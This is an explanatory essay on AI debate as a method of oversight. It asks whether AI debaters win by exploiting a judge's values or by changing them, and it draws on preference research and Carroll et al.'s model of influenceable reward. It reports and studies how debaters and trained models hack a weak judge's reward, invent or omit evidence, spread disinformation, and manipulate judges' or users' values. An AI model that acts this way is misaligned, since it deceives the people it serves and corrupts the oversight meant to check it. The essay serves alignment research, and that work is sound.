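# Exploiting a judge's existing values versus changing them in AI debate

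## What is AI debate, and how can a judge's values decide who wins?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue over their answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They distinguished three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can recognize a good result, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. At the hardest level, a person cannot tell whether even a finished answer is right. For these tasks, they suggested letting a second system criticize the answer, letting the first rebut the criticism, and so on until the dispute comes down to a point that a person can settle.

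Researchers have mostly asked whether such a judge ends up believing what is true. But the judge's answer to many questions depends on their values as well as their beliefs. A debater can win debates on these questions by appealing to values the judge already holds or by changing those values.

### The game and its reward

In the simplest version of AI debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. This decision is called the verdict. The debaters then receive zero-sum rewards, so whatever one gains, the other loses. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments have assigned them opposite sides.

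Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. Each debater picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the judge sees a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and treats its outcome as evidence about the rest of the tree. Bob's early lead depends on the judge liking warm weather, which facts about Bali can't establish. Neither debater tries to change that preference, and they argue instead about whether the judge can get a passport in time.

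The hope for AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies against an equally able opponent should usually lose, and systems that practise against copies of themselves should settle into honesty, because neither side could do better by switching to deceit. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can only carry out quick calculations, and who checks one unopposed answer, can handle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues presented this only as an analogy, and said that experiments were needed to find out whether lies really are harder to defend in front of people. The analogy also leaves out a possibility that matters for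 questions of value, because its judge is a fixed procedure, while a human judge may change during the debate.

A verdict on a single vacation matters because it can also serve as a training signal. Each win makes the winning style of argument a little more likely next time, and after training the system can answer questions without a debate or a judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training another model to predict how people would judge and using it in their place in most debates. That model would then learn the judges' quirks and pass them on to the trained system, affecting answers that no judge sees.

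Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely fixed the problem, but only after the researchers capped the length of critiques. In early runs without a cap, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers could detect these failures because every problem had a reference answer. They listed "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that have no such answer and where people would most need a method like debate.

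### Questions with an answer key, and questions without one

The standard experiments on debate use questions of the first kind. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories but hid the stories from them. Two human debaters had read the story and could show the judge short verified quotations. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for one answer and has an even chance of holding the wrong one. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which a person rates the output of one system that knows more than they do. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

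Researchers still usually compare debate with consultancy, though they have adjusted the setup somewhat. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant argue for its own answer, reasoning that debate too easily beats a consultant that must defend an answer it would reject. Results since 2023 have varied with the judge. In one analysis in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate improved one AI judge's accuracy and appeared to lower another's.

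Each of these figures compares a verdict with an answer that the experimenters already had. Even controversial subjects can have known answers. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assessed claims about COVID-19, on which people disagree bitterly, but the researchers could still mark each judge right or wrong.

Now suppose the question is whether it would be fair for a city to charge drivers to enter its centre. Part of the dispute is about factual beliefs, meaning what the judge takes to be true, for example about how many poor households drive to work, how far traffic would fall and where the money would go. The rest is about values, the things a judge cares about for their own sake and uses to evaluate options, such as fairness, children's health or the freedom to travel. The verdict depends on both what the judge thinks the charge would do and how much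 each effect matters to the judge.

If a hundred judges read a debate on the charge and seventy call the charge fair, nobody can say whether the judges were 70% or 30% accurate. Even if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers hold, experimenters have no agreed list of those answers to check verdicts against. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, saw that this difficulty applies to debate in general. People want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, because if they had one they would train on it directly. But without one, they cannot measure whether debate got the answer right. Irving and Askell advised starting with checkable questions and working towards "more complex, value-laden" ones, where they expected measurement to get harder.

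Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They could not compute the judge's accuracy on these questions, so they measured how often each debater won and how good its arguments looked to another model. These measures of persuasion don't show whether the judge was better off for being persuaded. Before each debate in which a model chose its own side, the researchers gave it a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's earlier opinion, such as a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge.

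Researchers can still measure how far a verdict moves without an answer key. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, fallacies or an early anchor for the judge's opinion. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average. (The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure describes hand-picked rhetoric rather than typical rhetoric.) The same design could measure the shift in the driving charge just as well, but without an answer key, a researcher could report only that a style of argument moved the judges, not that it moved them into error.

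Some questions have a partial answer key. Irving and Askell pointed to an experiment in which economists sent employers matched résumés under white-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicant an employer ought to hire, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so a debate that makes the name matter less has improved the judging. This works because the bias violates the judges' own principles. It doesn't help when two respectable values conflict, as they do over a charge on drivers.

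So a debate misleads the judge about facts, in the usual sense, if the judge comes away with a false belief about where the money would go. "Misled" needs another meaning when applied to the judge's values, and the early papers on debate begin to provide one.

### What the early papers said about values and judges

Irving and Askell defined human values, roughly, as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection." The correction matters because people answer hastily, lack expertise, run out of time and favour their own group. AI should be aligned with the answer a person would give if they were free of these limits, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call the end state of such reflection reflective equilibrium. On this view, a debate misleads a judge about values when it produces a verdict that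 the judge would reject after such reflection.

The definition is workable, but Irving and Askell did not rely on it heavily. They doubted that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgments come from a mix of intuition, emotion and some reasoning, and they expected individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing even after reflection. Where a question depends on that kind of disagreement, they wanted an AI system to recognise it and either choose something acceptable either way or return the question to humans for more deliberation. They did not address the problem that reflection starts from the judge's current values, so a judge whose values have shifted during the debate may reach a different equilibrium.

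The 2018 paper is more cautious about morality than its mathematics might suggest. Irving and colleagues had tried the game informally on photographs, with human debaters arguing over whether a hidden image showed a cat or a dog, and had found that lying was extremely difficult. They conceded that a reader could accept this and still doubt that debate works for "complex moral questions", and they asked, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They were worried that a judge would not change their mind. They assumed that some moral sentiments are wrong and that a good debate would correct them, so the founders of the method counted at least one kind of value change as a success. Any account of what goes wrong when a debater changes a judge's values has to allow for this kind of change.

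Irving and colleagues also worried that judges would be stubborn about facts. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already like its conclusion, a habit called belief bias, and a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be impossible to beat. They expected skilled debaters to learn to work on the bias itself, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to inflame, and hurt otherwise. Irving and Askell generalized this by describing debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust becomes less biased, while one who happily accepts whatever flatters an ethical bias ends up worse, and the best debater for such a judge "might be quite malicious." They guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but said they did not know which side people are on.

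Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debate formally, using a function τ(*q*, *a*, *w*) that measures how far an answer *a* to a question *q* lies from the truth in a world *w*. The error of a debate is τ for the winning answer, and a debate promotes truth to the extent that the best play by both sides keeps this error small. Their examples range from algebra to the choice between two immigration policies, where they warned that a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they let τ stand for how dissatisfied the diner would be. This works as long as the diner's tastes stay the same. But the model fixes the world before the debate begins, so if the debate changes those tastes, τ still measures dissatisfaction by the old ones, and someone has to decide whether they are still the right standard.

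Kovařík and Carey also distinguished two ways a judge can fall short. The first is predictable bias, which they illustrated with a judge who starts from the wrong probabilities but updates correctly on each new piece of evidence. This judge's error is entirely in factual beliefs. The second is manipulation, which their simple model could not represent. A debater might find and exploit a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats, which only need to be believable to work. They considered holding a second debate about whether a debater was arguing fairly, but said this could be harder to judge than the original question.

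### Two ways to win on values

A judge in the debate over the charge on drivers might care most about how it would treat poor households. The debater in favour tells her that the city will spend the revenue on bus routes through its poorest districts. In fact the plan puts nearly all of the money into a ring road, but the opponent doesn't catch this, and the judge votes for the charge. The debater has exploited her existing values without changing them or how she weighs them against each other. Exploiting existing values also includes winning by appealing to a value that the judge holds but would disown, such as a dislike of people from the suburbs.

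The same judge could instead face a debater that makes no false claims. It repeatedly describes the pleasure of quiet streets and treats worry about poor drivers as a sentimental habit that serious people outgrow. By the end, she cares much less about poor households and much more about calm and order, but her beliefs about what the charge would do haven't changed. She votes for the charge, and the debater has won by changing her values.

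## What exactly separates using a judge's values from changing them?

In the debates over the driving charge, one debater changed only what the judge believed and the other changed only what she cared about. Most debates will change both. To separate the two, we need a way to write down everything that can affect a verdict and identify which parts are values.

### A model of the verdict

Psychologists who study attitudes often use an expectancy-value model, which treats a person's opinion of something as a sum over its features. Dennis Chong and James Druckman used one in *Framing Theory* (2007), a review of research on how the presentation of an issue affects opinion. They wrote it as

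attitude = Σ vᵢ · wᵢ

where vᵢ is how good or bad the thing seems on dimension *i*, wᵢ is how much that dimension counts, and Σ means "add up the products." Their example was a housing development that someone expects to help the economy and harm the environment. That person's v is positive for the economy and negative for the environment, and the overall attitude depends on the size of each and on the weights.

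The term vᵢ is a problem for a study of values because it combines a factual belief with an evaluation. A resident might rate the development at −0.6 on the environment because she thinks the builders will drain a marsh, or because she thinks they will fell three trees and she can't bear to lose them. If her rating later rises to −0.2, she may have learned something about the builders or come to care less about trees. The change in the formula is the same in both cases.

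A small adaptation separates the two:

score = Σ wᵢ · bᵢ

Here bᵢ is a factual belief. It is the judge's estimate of how far an option serves value *i*, running from −1 if the option defeats the value completely to +1 if it serves the value completely. The evaluation now sits entirely in wᵢ, the weight of the value. The weights sum to 1, so one value can gain only if another loses. The judge accepts an option with a positive score and rejects one with a negative score. (Chong and Druckman's w stood for salience, which may differ from the weight a judge would give on reflection, and framing experiments bear on how far the two come apart.)

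The adapted version is close to one of the oldest such models, published by the psychologist Milton Rosenberg in 1956. As Tuncalp and Sheth describe it, a person's attitude to an object depends on how far they think it would attain or block each valued state, and on how important that state is to them. Rosenberg had in mind fundamental values such as individual freedom. Tuncalp and Sheth applied the model to shampoo, asking people to mark on a seven-point scale whether a brand would leave dandruff control "completely blocked" or "completely attained." They found that Rosenberg's weighted sum predicted people's liking for three brands less well than Sheth's own model, which had no importance weights. They also objected that a single total hides which belief was responsible for it. The formula may therefore be a poor description of how people think, but it is still useful for keeping track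 of beliefs and values, provided one looks at the separate entries as well as the total.

### Four ways to reverse a verdict

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to adopt an AI system for triage, which means sorting emergency patients by who needs treatment first. One AI debater argues for adopting it and another argues against. The judge cares about lives saved (with a weight of 0.4), equal treatment (0.4) and families' say in their relatives' care (0.2).

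She believes the system would spot dangerous cases sooner than the nurses do, so b₁ is 0.5. She also believes it would underrate patients with thin medical records, who tend to be poor, and sets b₂ at −0.6. Relatives would find it slightly harder to get a hearing, so b₃ is −0.1. Her score is

(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × −0.6) + (0.2 × −0.1) = 0.20 − 0.24 − 0.02 = −0.06

and she rejects the system. The debater in favor can reverse this in at least four ways.

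| What the debater does | What changes in the judge | New score | Are her values used or changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents new evidence about deaths | b₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.06 | Used |
| Persuades her that lives matter more than equality | Weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | +0.05 | Changed |
| Redefines equal treatment | b₂ rises from −0.6 to −0.2 | +0.10 | Disputed |
| Introduces a fourth value, a fair span of life | New value has weight 0.2 and b = 0.6; the old weights shrink by a fifth | +0.072 | Changed, if the value is new to her |

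New evidence about deaths changes the judge's estimate of what the system would do, but not how much weight she gives each of her values. In reweighting, the debater might dwell on patients who died in waiting rooms until she cares more about preventing such deaths and less about who waits longest, even though she doesn't think the deaths are any more common than before.

The shift in weights needed to reverse the verdict can be small. Each unit of weight that moves from equal treatment to lives saved adds 1.1 to the score (0.5 gained on lives saved and 0.6 no longer lost on equal treatment), so a shift of about 0.055 is enough here because the judge was nearly undecided. If she had thought the system would save hardly anyone, with b₁ at 0.1, the debater would have had to move almost a third of the total weight. Debaters can therefore win close questions with value changes too small for the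 judge to notice.

The fourth value is the view, which some people hold, that everyone is entitled to a reasonable length of life, so a patient of twenty should come before an equally sick patient of eighty-five. Suppose the system gives some priority to the young and the judge has never thought about the matter. If the debater convinces her that a fair span of life is worth caring about, she has acquired a new value. Her old weights fall to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, which keeps their proportions the same but makes them count for less in her decision.

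But she may have held the value all along. Perhaps she has always thought it worse when a child dies than when a very old person does, but didn't think of this when considering triage. In that case, the debater has reminded her of it, and the original list of three values was incomplete. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, which differ only in what she valued before the debate.

Saying that a judge's values changed does not mean the change was bad. The judge who comes to care about a fair span of life, for example, may be glad of the change.

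### The same route can be fair or exploitative

Changing a judge's verdict with new evidence is often innocent. If a good trial found that the system prevents many deaths, and the debater reports the trial accurately, including its limits, then the judge ought to raise b₁ to 0.8 and change her verdict. The debater has used her values as any honest adviser would.

If the debater invented the trial, the entries in the formula are the same. Her weights still haven't changed and b₁ is still 0.8, but this is a clear case of exploitation because she now approves a system that does less for her values than she believes.

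A debater can get the same result without a false statement. Suppose the trial is real but took place in hospitals with twice the usual number of nurses, and the debater doesn't mention the staffing. If the judge knew about it, she would put b₁ at 0.6, which gives a score of −0.02, and she would still reject the system, so the omission decided the debate. Debaters always leave something out, and most omissions are harmless. An omission matters here only if the missing fact would have brought the judge back to her earlier verdict.

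Even a true and complete claim can exploit a judge if it works through a value she would disown. Suppose the value she calls "families' say" is partly a wish that educated, persistent families like her own should get their way. The debater tells her, correctly, that relatives can appeal against the system's decisions and that educated families win most of the appeals. She raises b₃ from −0.1 to 0.3, her score becomes +0.02, and she votes for the system. The debater hasn't misled her, but if someone spelled out why she had changed her mind, she would be ashamed and might well take back her vote.

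So the formula can show that a debater won without changing the judge's values, but not that the debater won fairly. Fairness also depends on whether the claim was true, whether it was complete enough, and whether the judge endorses the value it appealed to.

### Why redefinition is disputed

When the debate starts, the judge takes equal treatment to mean that equally sick patients wait equally long. The debater argues that it means applying the same rule to everybody, and that a machine does this reliably while tired nurses with favorites do not. By the end, she thinks equal treatment involves some of each. b₂ has gone from −0.6 to −0.2, even though she still gives equal treatment a weight of 0.4 and still believes that patients with thin records would wait longer.

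On one reading, the debater has used the judge's existing value. People rarely know everything their principles imply, and she may have cared about consistent rules for years without connecting them to the word "equal." A colleague who pointed this out would be helping her apply a value she already had.

On the other reading, the debater has replaced one value with another and kept the name. The arithmetic allows this too. We can split equal treatment into two values, equal waits with b = −0.6 and a common rule with b = 0.4. Before the debate, the whole weight of 0.4 is on equal waits. Afterward, 0.24 is on equal waits and 0.16 is on the common rule, and together they contribute (0.24 × −0.6) + (0.16 × 0.4) = −0.08. The redefined value contributes the same amount in the table (0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08). The same event can therefore be described as a new belief about an old value or as a new set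 of weights, and the score is +0.10 either way.

The formula doesn't determine which reading is right because it takes the list of values as given. The answer depends on whether her earlier idea of equality already included common rules. If she had always objected that it was unequal for officials to bend rules for their friends, the first reading is better. If she had always thought a uniform rule unfair whenever it left poor patients waiting longer, the debater has replaced her value, because changing what a value means to the judge counts as changing the value. Many people will have no settled view on this, and then neither reading is clearly right.

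### Did the judge have values before anyone asked?

So far the example has assumed that the judge had weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 before the debate. Many psychologists of decision making doubt that people have such weights in advance. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued that people often build their preferences when someone asks for them. He began with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, whom Slovic sided with, says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

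If this is true of judges, the distinction between using their values and changing them is hard to maintain, because a debater can neither exploit nor change a weight that doesn't exist yet. A debater who persuades the judge to adopt weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be helping to set them for the first time, as would the opponent and even a neutral official who only asked for her opinion.

The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, and the other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on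 the riskier one. Their preference depended on whether they were choosing or pricing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, and still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a debate judge has.

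Something similar happens to the weight people give to human lives. Slovic describes a study in which people compared two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who have to choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important dimension, which is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to defend. A judge who must name a winner faces the same kind of choice, so the form of the verdict may give extra weight to whichever value she ranks first, even if neither debater tries to.

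Deciding can also change a judge's weights by itself. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students how desirable and how important various features of a job were, then had them choose between two invented offers. One paid better, and the other had a private office and a short commute. Nobody argued for either offer. Right after choosing, the students rated the features of their chosen job more favorably than before and those of the other job less favorably. The importance of features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8. So if the triage judge's weights fit her verdict better after a debate than before it, the debater may have contributed little to the change.

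These shifts mostly faded. Desirability ratings were back near their starting point a week later, and in a second experiment with 82 students they went back within about fifteen minutes in three of four groups. The weights recovered less fully. Features that had counted against the chosen job were still at 4.75 after a week, hardly above their low point. The students had no real jobs at stake, and Simon and colleagues expected shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision. Still, the study counts against the strongest form of the objection, because the students had some preferences before anyone asked them to choose. Their choices agreed with the preferences they had reported beforehand, and deciding exaggerated those preferences without reversing them.

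### What is stable enough to exploit

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that "people cannot know what they want in all possible situations," so they have to build specific preferences out of more basic values they already hold, using cues that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. The triage judge probably has no ready-made opinion about AI in emergency rooms, but she has presumably cared about saving lives and about fairness for most of her life. A debater can exploit those values, and has more room to do so because the judge must work out on the spot what they imply.

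An experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggests which parts are firm. They asked people to rate how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had a dollar value in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but the two groups gave nearly identical multipliers. A death from alcohol was rated at 0.91 times the standard in one group and 0.89 in the other, and the correlation between the groups across all 34 causes was 0.94. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, took this to mean that people held reliable views about which deaths were worse but attached no dollar figure to them. They thought the same was true of the environment, which people may value strongly without being able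 to price.

The judge's weights are probably like this. She may really care about lives and equality, and somewhat less about families' say, but she might have said 0.35 or 0.45 instead of 0.4 if the question had been asked in a different form.

Surveys that follow the same people for years support the idea of a stable core. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked 1,599 Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020 and compared the order in which each person ranked nine broad values, such as security and benevolence. The average correlation was 0.61 and the median 0.70, where 1 would mean no change in the order, and the youngest generation was the least stable. They also checked, for each value, whether people who rated it higher than others did in 2008 still did so later. That correlation averaged 0.53 between surveys one to three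 years apart and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If values were changing quickly, it should have fallen much further over the longer gap, so a good part of the apparent instability is probably noise in the answers.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that the values of adults in Germany keep developing, though more slowly than those of young people. This change is slow enough that, for a debate lasting an afternoon, the judge's values that morning still provide a baseline.

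Values should also stay consistent across questions, and most people's seem to. Winship, discussing data from the political scientist William Jacoby, reports that when people compared values in pairs, 90 to 94% put any three in a consistent order. With four values, about a fifth were inconsistent. Some of the consistent people had probably guessed between values they couldn't separate and got a consistent order by luck, so Winship estimates that about a third have no real order. For that third, Slovic's umpire may be right. If the triage judge is one of them, there may be no fact about whether she put lives above equality before the debate.

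Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) similarly argued in *The Strength of Issues* that voters' policy opinions look unstable mainly because single survey questions measure them badly, and that averaging many questions on the same broad issue reveals steadier views. Policy opinions mix values with beliefs, so this is only indirect evidence about values, but it suggests that one unstable answer from a judge is a poor reason to conclude that she has no view.

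Psychologists disagree about what such stability means. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepted that context often shapes preferences but argued that much of the evidence that people construct preferences reflects how hard they find it to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs. He thought people also have inherent preferences that don't depend on context. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), objected that it is unclear what an inherent preference is, and that constructed preferences can also be stable. A person might construct a preference afresh each time and get the same result.

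The distinction between using and changing values can hold on either view, even if the judge has no weights stored in her head. It requires only that, without the debate, she would have come to roughly the same weights on different days and when asked in different ways. Those weights are the baseline, and a debater changes her values by moving her away from it.

### Where the line stays blurred

This kind of baseline is a range, and a close verdict can go either way within it. Suppose the judge always gives families' say a weight of 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 between lives saved and equal treatment, with each getting between 0.33 and 0.47 depending on the day. With her original beliefs, her score then runs from −0.137 to +0.017, so she usually rejects the system but would sometimes have accepted it without hearing any argument. If a debater wins by moving her to 0.47 for lives saved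 and 0.33 for equal treatment, her weights are still within the range, and it would be a stretch to say that her values changed. If she ends at 0.7 and 0.1, she is far outside the range, and her values plainly did change. The table's weights of 0.5 and 0.3 are just outside the range, and a slightly wider one would include them.

A fact can also change the weights. The judge may want families to have a say partly because she thinks relatives catch doctors' mistakes. Suppose the debater honestly shows her that they almost never do, and she realizes that this was her only reason. She moves the whole 0.2 to lives saved, and her score rises to +0.06. She has only corrected a belief, though in the formula it looks like reweighting. She never cared about families' say for its own sake, so by the definition used here it wasn't one of her values, and its weight should have been counted under lives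 saved from the start. Judges don't always know which of their concerns matter to them only as a means to something else.

A single speech can both use a judge's values and change them. Suppose the debater's evidence raises b₁ from 0.5 to only 0.6, and the stories that come with it shift the weights slightly, to 0.43, 0.37 and 0.2. The evidence alone would leave the score at −0.02 and the stories alone would leave it at −0.027, so in either case the judge would still reject the system. Together they raise the score to +0.016, and she accepts.

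## Does training reward debaters for exploiting values, for changing them, or for both?

Training on verdicts rewards debaters both for exploiting a judge's values and for changing them. In the triage case, a debater that wins earns the same reward whether it reported a real trial, invented one or persuaded the judge to care less about equality, because the reward depends only on who won. The method a debater learns therefore depends on which one it finds most easily and how often an opponent can counter it.

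### Which route costs least?

To reverse the triage verdict, a debater can raise the judge's estimate of the lives saved from 0.5 to just over 0.65, or shift a little of her weight from equal treatment to lives saved. Her weights may be easier to move than her beliefs if she is a statistician who has read every trial of the system, but her beliefs may be easier to move if she has spent her career fighting for equal access and knows little about software. Because training reinforces whatever wins, a model can learn to change values even if that was never its goal.

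An opponent can change which tactic works best for a debater. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an invented trial would persuade 60% of judges if nobody answered it, but an opponent can expose it three times out of four, which leaves 15%. A vivid appeal that shifts the judge's weights would persuade only 30% unanswered, but the opponent can undo it just one time in three, which leaves 20%. The debater therefore does best by lying about the trial when it has no opponent, and by changing the judge's values when it has one. Adding an opponent could thus make debaters more honest about facts and more inclined to change judges' values.

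It is unclear whether changes to a judge's values are harder to undo than false factual beliefs. An opponent can check an invented trial against the record, but no record shows how much equality should matter. Still, the opponent can make its own appeal, and the judge has long-held values to return to. Two equally able debaters might pull the judge in opposite directions, so that the weight she gives each value ends up roughly where it started. This works only if both values are equally easy to strengthen, and a debater who can describe a patient dying in a waiting room may have an advantage over one who has to defend fair average waiting times.

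Existing experiments provide little evidence about how much of a debater's effect on the judge an opponent can undo. Liu and colleagues added jargon and fallacies to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so their result shows how far such rhetoric moves judges when the opponent doesn't respond to it. Carro and colleagues compared debates in which both sides speak at once with debates in which they take turns. When they took turns, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in nearly every pairing of models. The second debater could read each argument before replying, but the advantage may come partly from making the final argument, which no one can rebut.

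The closest evidence on what training to win produces comes from simulated elections. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates. Twenty simulated voters with different personalities compared pairs of statements, and the model then trained on the statements most voters preferred. In one version, it also learned to predict the voters' reasons. After that training, Llama's statements beat those of its untrained version in about 55% of comparisons. The share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23% to 25%, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful.

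The disinformation clearly exploits existing values, since it wins votes by giving voters false beliefs. The populism is harder to classify because El and Zou did not measure the voters' values before and after. A statement about "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution" might appeal to a loyalty the voter already has or make that loyalty stronger. The increases are small, but they show that training on wins alone can encourage both falsehoods and inflammatory appeals at once. The voters read the two statements side by side with no rebuttals, but having an opponent who can reply does not guarantee that training will favor better arguments. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained initially learned to win by writing more.

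### A model of people who change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked more generally which of a person's wants an AI system should serve if it can change them. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order some. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, even if she would earlier have been horrified by the change.

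The usual mathematical model of an AI system acting over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so the model can't represent a person changing their mind.

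Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process includes a parameter θ for the person's "cognitive state." Each value of θ has its own reward function Rθ, so the same action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. An action affects both the state of the world and θ. The model specifies the probability of each new pair (*s*′, θ′) given the current state *s*, the current θ and the action *a*.

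Carroll and colleagues defined θ broadly, to include a person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluation of what the AI does, because current methods of learning from human feedback can't separate these things. For example, a system that observes people clicking on clickbait may infer that they prefer it. Carroll and colleagues thought a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, but left this open because they expected separating the two to be very difficult in practice. In the triage example, θ would include both the judge's weights and her estimates of what the system does. It would change both when a debater invents a trial and when a debater changes her values, so the model covers both ways of winning but doesn't distinguish them.

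Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. If it exposes him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then stops, he goes back to normal. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and he holds this view even about times when he might have come to believe them. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories on three days in a row. There are at least three ways to add up the result:

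- *Real-time reward* scores each day by what Bob thinks at the time. The first day costs 100 and the next two earn 100 each, for a total of +100.
- *Final reward* scores all three days by what Bob thinks at the end, for a total of +300.
- *Initial reward* scores all three days by what Bob thought at the beginning, for a total of −300.

So the system should convert Bob under the first two rules but not under the third. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because in his natural state he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once converted he wants it always to show them. More data about Bob wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because in the example the system already knows exactly what he wants in each state.

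### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which evaluations should count. The table shows what the system would do under each rule if Bob started in his natural state and had at least three days with it.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him | Rewards changing people into ones who give higher scores |
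| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Disregards what he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he wanted first |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, with no influence on his development allowed | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence too |
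| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which Bob is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that he could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Most of the rules work well for Bob, but each has problems in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, initial reward favors keeping him one and converting him again if he stops believing. Asking him again later may not help, because he may just repeat that he wants more of the same.

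Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their starting values. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. An AI system optimizing for that ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will hate it once he begins. Optimizing natural shifts reward leads to the same result. Myopic reward fails on clickbait, which pleases a reader now but later leaves them disillusioned with the system.

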